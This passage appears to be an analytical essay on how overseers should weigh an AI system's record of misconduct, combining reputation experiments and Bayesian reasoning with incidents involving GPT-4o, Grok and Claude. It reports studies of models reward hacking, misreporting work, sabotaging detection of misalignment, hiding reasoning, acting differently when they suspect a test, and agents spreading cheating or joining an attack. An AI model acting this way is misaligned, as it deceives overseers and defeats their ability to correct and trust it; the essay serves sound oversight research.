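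They tested this on 1,878 American adults in June 2021. Each participant rated five possible leaders of an imaginary country, Arcadia, which was in a dispute with the United States over a sea route. The researchers randomly varied each leader's past and asked how likely the leader was to send in the navy if the United States imposed a blockade. The figures below compare leaders who stood firm with leaders who backed down in the same situation.

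| What the leader had done | Increase in the chance that a participant expected force |
|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 points |
| Used violence against protesters | 24 points |
| Taken power in a coup | 11 points |
| Refused to compromise over health care | 7 points |
| Gone ahead with a controversial speech | about 2 points |

The effects of fighting in a crisis and of suppressing protests were statistically indistinguishable. But in a smaller experiment about a future Chinese leader, with 486 participants, the effect of suppressing protests was about 80% as large as that of standing firm in an earlier crisis when measured on a six-point scale, and two-thirds as large on a yes-or-no measure. The effects ranked in much the same order in both experiments, and that order matched participants' ratings of how important each choice was and how similar its costs were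 to those of war.

Goldfien and colleagues also varied how the Chinese leader responded to terrorism. Participants expected more resolve from a leader who ran a lawful police campaign than from one who made a deal with the terrorists, and they expected the most from one who burned down a village suspected of sheltering terrorists. Since the responses dealt with an equally important problem, this supports the idea that similarity to war matters. But a leader who burns down a village also looks wicked, and people may expect wicked leaders to do more bad things of every kind. The researchers partly accept this, and suggest that observers treat a lack of ethics as a sign of willingness to use force.

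We can't tell whether participants were right to draw these conclusions, because the leaders they judged were imaginary and had no later behaviour to check the predictions against. If real leaders who suppress protests are no more willing to go to war than others, the 24 points reflect a mistake, however consistently people make it.

The two conditions are still a useful guide for overseers of AI. An agent that gets around a blocked file to finish a programming task has faced much the same choice it would face if a payment system refused a transaction. The act is even more informative if the agent was absorbed in finishing the task and had no sign that anyone was assessing it. A tasteless joke meets neither condition very well. It may make overseers dislike a system, but it is weak evidence of how the system will handle passwords unless something in its training connects the two behaviors.

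### Watching an AI system succeed and fail

Participants in these surveys judged people, whereas *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people revise their trust in a machine. It reanalyses an experiment in which 240 participants worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each task had ten questions. For each question, participants saw the system's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the system was to be right in future. This produced 7,200 estimates.

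To judge whether people revised their estimates enough, the researchers compared them with a Bayesian benchmark. If someone initially expects the system to be right with probability $p_0$, and then sees it get $c$ answers right and $f$ wrong, the benchmark estimate is

$$p=\frac{S\,p_0+c}{S+c+f}.$$

Here $S$ measures how firmly the person held the initial belief, expressed as an equivalent number of earlier answers. Someone who starts at 80% with $S=10$ reasons as though the system had already got eight out of ten answers right.

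Estimates moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be a perfect match). The average was low because 67% of the estimates had not changed since the previous question, rather than because people generally made small adjustments. Among the estimates that had changed, the slope was 0.949. Biswas and colleagues caution that this second figure does not prove people are nearly perfect learners, since it leaves out every case in which they did not respond.

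An unchanged estimate is also hard to interpret, because the participant may have learned nothing or may have become slightly more confident and not bothered to move from 80 to 82. The benchmark is also imperfect, because the researchers had to assume that $S$ was 10 for 216 of the 720 combinations of participant and task. For the rest, they inferred $S$ from what participants said they would believe after one right or wrong answer. A person who has used similar systems for years might reasonably have a much higher $S$ and hardly change their estimate.

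Underreaction is easier to call a mistake for the participants whose $S$ came from their own answers, because they adjusted less than they had said they would. Overseers can make the same comparison if they write down in advance how much an out-of-character action would lower their trust.

Whether participants changed their estimates depended on how far the outcome was from what they had expected. This matters for interpreting responses to failure, because a trusted system's failures are further from people's expectations than its successes.

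### Why failures weigh more and trust returns slowly

Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad news more weight than equally informative good news. Unbiased updating can look like negativity bias. For the person who starts at 80% with $S=10$, a correct answer raises the benchmark estimate to 81.8%, and a wrong one lowers it to 72.7%. The failure moves the estimate four times as far as the success because the person expected successes to be four times as common.

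Rounding makes the difference look larger. If this person reports only multiples of five, the success leaves the report at 80 and the failure moves it to 75. To a researcher, the person would appear to respond to failure and ignore success, even though their belief followed Bayes' rule exactly. A fairer test for negativity bias would use people who start at 50%, because a success and a failure should then move their estimates equally far. If failure still moved them further, that would suggest bias.

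A large change in behaviour isn't proof of negativity bias either. Suppose a failure does 20 times as much harm as a success does good. The system is then worth using only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Overseers whose estimate rises from 4% to 5% should stop using it, although their beliefs have barely changed. They would show bias only if they also claimed that the system had become much less reliable.

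Trust can also rationally return slowly. On the same benchmark, it takes $p_0/(1-p_0)$ successes to bring an estimate back to where it was before one failure, whatever the value of $S$. Someone who started at 80% needs 4 successes, someone who started at 99% needs 99, and someone who started at 99.9% needs 999. The more reliable a system seemed before the failure, the longer it takes to return to its old estimate, although it may still look much better than its rivals in the meantime. If overseers thought a system was 99% reliable and demand 10,000 clean runs after one failure, they are asking for far more than the benchmark requires, unless they now suspect something worse than ordinary error.

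That suspicion can make the timing of failures important. The benchmark counts only right and wrong answers, so two failures have the same effect whether they come together or far apart. This is appropriate for a system with a fixed error rate, but not for one that may have changed. In the earlier example of a system that may change unseen, two departures in a row after a long clean record raise the probability that the system is untrustworthy to 99%, and it takes about 75 clean periods to bring it back below 5%. If 50 clean periods separate the two departures, the second raises the probability to only 61%, and it takes about 35 clean periods to bring it back below 5%.

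It therefore makes sense for overseers to regain trust more slowly after clustered failures if the clustering suggests that the system has changed. But failures also cluster when they share an outside cause, such as a broken tool or an ambiguous instruction. If one such cause produced twenty failures in an afternoon, overseers who multiplied twenty likelihood ratios together, as if the failures were independent, would count the same evidence twenty times. They should find out what the failures had in common before deciding whether the clustering is a reason to trust the system less.

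### From participants to overseers

None of the participants in these experiments was responsible for a foreign ministry or an AI system. Yoder and Haynes point out that officials may be more rational than students, in which case they would cooperate more than the students did. But many of the students were economics majors, who may be unusually good at working out which choices a game rewards. Goldfien and colleagues cite a comparison of 162 experimental effects in matched samples of elites and the public, which found no statistically significant difference in 88% of cases. This is reassuring, but samples of officials tend to be small, which can make real differences hard to detect.

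The survey participants also had an easier task than overseers usually do. They read a sentence or two describing a leader's reputation, and everyone in the same group read the same description. Overseers have to put a system's record together from logs, test results and colleagues' impressions, and may disagree about what the record contains before they start to interpret it. Survey participants also lost nothing by being wrong about Russia or Arcadia, so they could react strongly without risk. People in the laboratory game did lose money when they made mistakes, but at most a dollar or two at a time.

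The largest gap is in the length of the record. Ten questions per task cannot reproduce watching an agent complete 10,000 runs and then misbehave once. A realistic experiment would need a very long run of uneventful trials, and participants would probably stop paying attention well before the agent misbehaved. Overseers are liable to do the same, so keeping participants alert would remove one of the conditions researchers most need to study.

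## Whose record it is: leaders and states, models and versions

A record of 10,000 clean runs is good evidence about a system only if that system produced all of them. Governments face a similar problem when a foreign leader leaves office. If the outgoing president backed down in two crises, rivals have to decide whether this reflects on the country or only on the president. If it reflects only on the president, the country can lose its bad reputation by electing somebody else.

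### Leaders and states

In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth sampled 42 prominent works on reputation and found that 69% treated the country as the bearer of the reputation and 21% the leader. They argue that a reputation should attach to whoever has the most influence over the decision. Past decisions mostly reveal a dictator's character when the dictator decides alone, but they reveal more about the country when a parliament, a party and several ministries constrain the leader. If successive leaders all come from the same schools and hold the same views, one leader's conduct also helps predict the next one's.

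In an August 2014 experiment, 1,804 Americans read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The descriptions randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether its current leader had been in charge then, and whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. On average, participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 35% if it had backed down before and 80% if it had not. The record made a difference of 35 percentage points even when a different leader had been in charge, so participants were judging the country as well as the person. When the same leader was still in office, the effect of the record grew by 16 points if the leader had very little control and 24 if the leader had complete control. In a second experiment, about a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran, these increases were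 only 5 and 11 points, respectively.

The pattern supports the theory, but the 16 points are odd. If a leader has very little control, it should hardly matter whether that leader was in office last time. Participants may have doubted the description or given too much weight to the most visible person. Renshon and colleagues also told them how much control the leader had, which real governments have to work out. The researchers accept that their theory applies only where observers can judge a leader's control, and they trust the direction of the effects more than the size.

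Danielle Lupton's book, which Debs and colleagues review, is about how new leaders acquire reputations. Lupton used survey experiments and a study of how Khrushchev judged Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. Lupton argues that a leader's statements and actions have the greatest effect early on, when observers know least, and that the reputation is then hard to change. In the experiment on leadership transitions, the new leader's own conduct mattered a great deal, whatever the predecessor's reputation.

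Bayes' rule also implies that early acts should move beliefs more than later ones. Suppose observers expect a leader to keep a promise with probability 90%, but their confidence rests on the equivalent of only two earlier promises. One broken promise lowers the estimate to 60%. If their confidence rests on the equivalent of 50 promises, the estimate falls only to 88%. But observers who have seen a great deal are making a mistake if they still give extra weight to the first few acts. If the leader's type is fixed, the order of the evidence makes no difference to the final belief, and if the type can change, the latest evidence should count for more.

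One of the reviewers, Jennifer Spindel, asks whether a leader's reputation starts to form before the leader takes office. President Biden, for example, had already spent decades in Congress. When a new version of an AI model is released, there is also already some evidence about it, from its developer's tests and its predecessor's record. How much the predecessor's record should count depends on how similar the two versions are, which the developer knows much better than its customers.

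### What a product name covers

An AI product has more parts that can change than a government has leaders. Besides its weights, it has a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It may also have a memory of earlier sessions, tools such as a web browser, and software that decides when the model uses them. Any of these can change while the product keeps its name. The company can change too. xAI launched the chatbot Grok, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* names SpaceXAI as the company apologising to Grok's users in 2026.

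Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe the product name as a container and the parts inside as a configuration. Ratings are attached to the name, although the configuration produces the behaviour. Agents with different names may also share most of what determines their behaviour, since most of the agents in a 2025 index relied on just three families of models. An incident with one agent can therefore be informative about another.

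Renshon and colleagues' idea about influence suggests how to divide an AI system's record among its parts. If an agent leaks a password because of its system prompt, overseers learn little about other products that use the same weights, but they learn a lot if the weights caused the leak. A foreign ministry has to guess who was behind a decision, while overseers can often find out which part was responsible by replacing one part at a time and repeating the situation.

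### Can a language model have a reputation?

Hu and colleagues think reputation is the wrong tool for governing language model agents. They list eight conditions that a reputation system needs. The rated party must keep the same identity, behave consistently over time and meet the same people repeatedly. Both it and the community must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe its behaviour. It must lose something it cares about when its reputation suffers, and a new identity must be hard to get. Others must also learn from seeing it punished.

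Humans roughly meet these conditions because they have bodies that persist, suffer and can't be copied, but language model agents, the argument goes, do not. Their parts are replaceable, a prompt can change their manner completely, and use doesn't change their weights. An agent told in its prompt that it has been punished may produce contrite sentences, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears the prompt. An operator can also delete an agent with a bad reputation and start an identical one under a new name within seconds.

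This argument is persuasive for agents run by strangers on the open internet. A dishonest operator could collect good ratings by having an agent complete thousands of small transactions in a few hours, then cheat on a large one. The operator could also earn trust with a good model and quietly substitute a worse one.

The argument is less persuasive about overseers who know what they are running. A reputation helps others predict behaviour and gives the rated party a reason to behave well, but only the second effect requires sensitivity to punishment. Doctors use a drug's record to predict its effects, even though they cannot deter the drug. If a system were indifferent to losing trust, its good record would be easier to interpret, because it would have no reason to behave well just to keep that trust. Hu and colleagues also warn about agents that cooperate until they have gained enough trust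 to exploit. But such an agent is responding to the prospect of losing trust, so it is sensitive to sanctions even if it has no memory of past punishment.

The ease of copying an AI system can be a weakness, but it also gives overseers far more evidence than any government has about a leader. If 1,000 identical copies each complete 30 representative runs, 30,000 in total, without a departure, overseers can be 95% confident that the departure rate in such work is below about one in 10,000. Copying also makes a single departure more serious, because a flaw in one copy's weights is present in all of them, whereas one official's disloyalty is weak evidence about the rest of a ministry. These inferences require the copies to be doing similar work under similar instructions, and 30,000 runs without a particular trigger provide no evidence of what happens when it appears.

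Hu and colleagues recommend a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. They also recommend continuous monitoring and automatic intervention. Resetting the record makes sense only if the record of an unchanged configuration is worth something, so the proposal does not imply that reputation can never work for agents. They leave open how large a change should trigger a reset. If every corrected typo in a prompt erased the record, overseers would struggle to build one. A better rule would discount the old record according to how much the changed part influences the behaviour in question.

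### GPT-4o: a new version under the old name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new one. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives the example of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations and received one celebrating hunger. Users correctly blamed the update for this behavior.

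According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had seen enough by Sunday 27 April to change the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had said only that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

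The timing suggested that the update was the cause, and OpenAI could compare the new version directly with the old one. But it could not say how much each part of the update had contributed, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. To find out, it would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different part each time.

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the remark about holding it in check suggests that the update strengthened an existing tendency. If so, the departure reflected both a change in the system and objectives it already had, and restoring the old version removed only the change.

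OpenAI had some warning, because some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users liked the version. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts. That approval was poor evidence about sycophancy. People tend to like a model that flatters them, so a sycophantic model was at least as likely to win their approval as a sound one.

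### Grok: old instructions in a new prompt

For several hours on 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Observers soon offered several explanations. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a published instruction, added the previous weekend, not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Members of Congress suspected a deeper cause and asked in a letter why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected Grok's training data and weights (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm*, 2025). They also quoted Grok's own explanation, that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had "dialed down the woke filters".

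xAI gave a different account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model had accidentally added obsolete instructions to what Grok received. They told it to speak bluntly without fear of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI had noticed the posts that morning, and it published the cause late on Friday 11 July, so the search took less than four days.

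xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether the behaviour changed, to identify the instructions responsible. In a letter to Congress obtained by Jewish Insider, its head of legal affairs added that nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that other services using the same model had behaved normally. If this is right, Grok's explanation of its own behaviour was wrong. A model ordinarily has no access to information about who edited the software around it or why, and Grok may have taken its explanation from Musk's public boast about improvements four days earlier. Overseers should give such self-explanations little weight unless the model had access to the relevant facts.

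The ablations and the comparison with other services are good evidence that the instructions triggered the posts, though both come from a company with an interest in the answer. They don't rule out the weights as a contributing cause. The lines that xAI blamed don't mention Jews or Hitler. xAI says they led Grok to echo extremist posts, but a different model with the same instructions might have been blunt without being antisemitic. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same instructions and the same threads. If only Grok praised Hitler, its weights would be part of the cause.

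The incident also belongs on the company's record. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 an xAI employee, without asking anyone for confirmation, told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, xAI blamed another unauthorised change to the prompt for Grok's posts about "white genocide" in South Africa (The Decoder, 2025). It promised new checks, and after the July posts lawmakers asked what those checks had been in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). By xAI's own account, faulty instructions had changed Grok's behaviour three times in about five months. That gives overseers a rough estimate of the switching rate, which they usually have to guess.

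A new version, Grok 4, came out the day after the posts and picked up its predecessor's reputation from the web. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched online and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI then added an instruction that Grok should not base its answers on the stated beliefs of past versions.

### Claude: faults in the machinery

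Anthropic took much longer to explain why Claude had got worse in August and September 2025. The Decoder (2025) quotes a Reddit user who found Claude "significantly dumber". Others accused Anthropic of running an inferior service to save money, but Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) denies this.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. None involved a change to the model's weights or prompt.

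The routing fault began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and took another two weeks to finish rolling out the fix. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the early complaints had looked like normal variation. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, and three overlapping faults produced contradictory reports.

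Anthropic also had some reason to discount complaints. In August 2024, users had said that Claude was becoming less helpful, and Willison (2024) reproduces the company's reply that it had changed neither the model nor the systems running it. If users complain roughly as often when nothing has changed as when something has, complaints alone have a likelihood ratio near 1. Specific symptoms are more useful, because a company secretly saving money might serve a weaker model but would have no reason to put Thai characters into English answers.

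Comparing platforms helped to distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the systems that serve it. Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their own cloud services, and the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. If the weights had been at fault, the problem should have appeared wherever the model ran.

These faults also complicate the argument about identical copies. After a request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange usually went there too. One programmer could therefore get poor results all afternoon while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing, and both of their reports would be accurate. The copies had the same weights but behaved differently, so an average over all of them would have hidden how bad the affected ones were. Overseers who want to pool the records of many copies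 therefore need to log which servers and software each one ran on.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had similar trouble in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product: the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new instruction to write briefly made its programming worse. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's developer interface were unaffected, which again suggested that the weights were not the cause. Anthropic had promised more sensitive tests after the 2025 faults, but its tests did not at first reproduce these problems either, so a clean result was weak evidence that the users were wrong.

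## Experiments on models: whether one departure predicts others

Once overseers know which weights, prompt and software produced a departure, they still have to decide whether to expect more, and of what kind. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that cheating on unimportant tasks foreshadows worse conduct when more is at stake. This is right only if different kinds of misconduct are correlated, so that a model that cheats on a programming test is also more likely than other models to hide a mistake or misuse a password. Researchers can test this much more directly on models than on heads of state, but they first need to know how much a model's conduct varies by chance.

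### How much conduct varies from run to run

A model can be inconsistent even when nothing in the task encourages misbehavior. Suppose it answers easy questions correctly on 97% of tries. If its errors are random, it will get the same question right five times in a row only about 86% of the time. If particular wordings reliably cause the errors, it will fail those versions of a question every time and pass the others every time. Overseers trying to reproduce a departure should therefore repeat the exact wording several times before changing it.

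Cheating also varies widely between models. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

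Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which is enough to reveal a frequent habit but not a rare one. A model that cheats in one run out of 20 has a 77% chance of getting through five runs without cheating. Cheating can also be concentrated in a few environments, which an average rate doesn't show. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated at an average rate of about 10% on another set of tests, but hardly ever cheated outside two of the test environments. Overseers who treated 10% as a general rate would overestimate the risk in most environments and greatly underestimate it in those two.

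In more complicated situations, the same model can behave in opposite ways. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model sent investors a notice with a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and relabelled the payment in the accounts. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found more evidence, leaked it to the lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Someone who saw only one run could have concluded that the model was too obedient, properly careful or out of control, depending on the run. Another AI system played the founder and his surroundings, so some of the variation came from differences in the conversation.

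The wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5% when the instructions listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. In four models, however, stricter wording increased cheating. Each combination of model, task and wording was run only once, for a total of 1,518 runs, so chance could explain some of these reversals. Under the stricter instructions, cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test. This shift fits a tendency to pass the challenge by any available route better than a misunderstanding about whether web use was allowed, which would give a model no reason to probe those systems.

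(Sensitivity to wording is not peculiar to misconduct. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how unusual models' descriptions of imaginary creatures are, comes with a warning against comparing scores from different wordings of its prompt.)

### Faults that spread through training

The best evidence that different kinds of misconduct go together comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after models they trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to produce the effect, and the rate of broad misalignment was about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. These rates depend on which questions the researchers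 asked, so they do not measure how often such a model would misbehave at work.

It is unusual to train a model on insecure code deliberately. Cheating is a more realistic starting point because developers can reward it by accident. They train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and a flawed scoring system can give cheating a high score. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training scenarios with such flaws. In all four, models learned to exploit the flaws without being told to cheat.

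In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming environments from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, misconduct rose sharply on every test of misalignment when the model learned to cheat. The model cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and gave reassuring answers about its goals that contradicted its private reasoning. When the researchers had it work on their own project's code, it tried in 12% of cases to weaken their ability to detect cheating and other misalignment.

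Checking a few pieces of a model's work gives noisy evidence about whether it is misaligned. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of sabotage, an overseer who checked five pieces of this model's work would find no sabotage 53% of the time, even though the model was misaligned on many other measures.

The study is strong evidence that learning to cheat can cause other misconduct. It is weaker evidence that a model caught cheating has those other faults, because a model can learn to cheat without developing them. When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but the broader misconduct disappeared, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted in thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Strict instructions not to cheat made the broader misconduct worse, as the title of The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking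 prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* indicates. One explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to break rules in general only when cheating is forbidden.

Two models could therefore cheat equally often but behave very differently in other ways. An outside overseer who sees the cheating can't tell which kind of training produced it. The developer may be able to, and should disclose whether the training environments rewarded cheating and what instructions the model was given about it.

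We can also look for the connection across models that developers have released. Gray Swan's newest reports give three models' scores for cheating and for how often an attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons got past their safeguards:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
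| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The order is the same in every column, which fits the idea that a model that behaves well or badly in one way tends to do so in others. But there are only three models, and two come from the same company. A developer that works hard on one problem probably works hard on the others, which would produce this pattern even if cheating didn't affect anything else in a model.

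### Good conduct often stays local

The effects of good training may not spread to new settings, even when those of bad training do. Anthropic tried to repair its cheating model with a standard method, training it on human preferences in ordinary conversations. The model then behaved well in conversation but kept misbehaving in agentic tasks, where it acts on its own with tools. Its good record in conversation was accurate, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it when giving the model a programming job.

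Later work by Anthropic is a little more encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misconduct to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

Good habits can spread as well as bad ones, as when training on advice carried over to the model's own conduct. Cheating that the instructions allowed, however, did not spread to other misconduct. Both good and bad behaviour seem to spread further when training links them to a general reason or attitude than when it rewards a particular response. This is a hypothesis from a handful of studies, and researchers are also less likely to report a fault that stays narrow because it makes a less interesting paper.

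A test score therefore gives overseers the weakest evidence when the developer trained the system on similar cases. An AI system that refuses every staged bribe after training on thousands of practice bribes may have learned only to refuse bribes.

### Cheating that passes between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, so misconduct can spread among them without any change to a model's weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to use tricks to pass the test, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish honestly.

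Working alone, agents that ran on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of who had submitted what. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Cheating also rose without a teammate's example. Single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

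Labelling the cheat as rejected gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. This may be partly because the record included code that passed a test honest code could not pass. A warning from an honest teammate helped a lot if it came before the cheat had been accepted, when 20% of agents cheated, but much less if it came afterwards, when 82% did.

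The most useful experiments for predicting later conduct gave agents a second problem and an empty record. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect. Overseers who find that an agent has cheated should check what it had been reading before they conclude much about its objectives. Cheats by agents that had read the same record share a cause, so they are not independent evidence.

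Models still differ in how they respond to the same pressure. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. This is much more informative than 84 clean runs without temptation would be, since a single accepted cheat led between 58% and 96% of agents running on three OpenAI models to cheat. But the result doesn't extend to every kind of cheating, because peralice found that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on a different set of tests. Those tests took a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, though haste is a poor explanation for a gap between 0% and 30%.

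All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a similar case in which nothing was planted. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them then joined an attack on another company.

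### What a clean test record is worth

All of this evidence comes from tests, and models are getting better at recognising them. The UK's AI Security Institute checks models before their release for properties that help overseers catch misconduct. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the detail that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

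Suppose a badly motivated system misbehaves in 30% of the runs it takes for real and never in a run it suspects is a test, while a sound system never misbehaves. If the bad system never suspects a test, seven clean runs cut the odds that it is bad by more than a factor of ten. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, overseers need 191 clean runs for the same reduction. If it always recognizes the scenarios as tests, repeating them doesn't help. These numbers may somewhat overstate the problem, because a model that considers whether it is in a test does not always conclude that it is, and a sound model may wonder about it too.

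Researchers have also manipulated models' suspicion that they are being tested, to see whether it changes their conduct. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited models' written reasoning. Covert misconduct became more common when passages in which a model recognised a test were removed, and less common when such passages were inserted. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* (akulakov) describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. In about 29% of test sessions, this activity indicated awareness of an evaluation that the model's reasoning did not mention. When the researchers suppressed that activity, deception and cooperation with misuse rose modestly but consistently.

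The simplest manipulation is to tell the model that it is being tested. Peralice added a line to one environment saying that it was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line may have worked partly as a hint about what the tester wanted, so this does not prove that Fable 5.2 behaves well only when watched. But it does show that the same model can cheat at very different rates in almost the same situation.

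Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged its project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a similar rate. A model might treat a suspected test as a story in which its actions harm nobody. If so, its misconduct there gives overseers weaker evidence of how it would treat a real project.

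A model can also behave well for the wrong reason without ever wondering whether a test is real. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for models that do whatever they believe the grader rewards. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward some feature $f$, such as a style of code, while the developer prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

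$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f).$$

If the first copy uses the feature in 80% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 points and the model is siding with the grader. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that sided with the developer.

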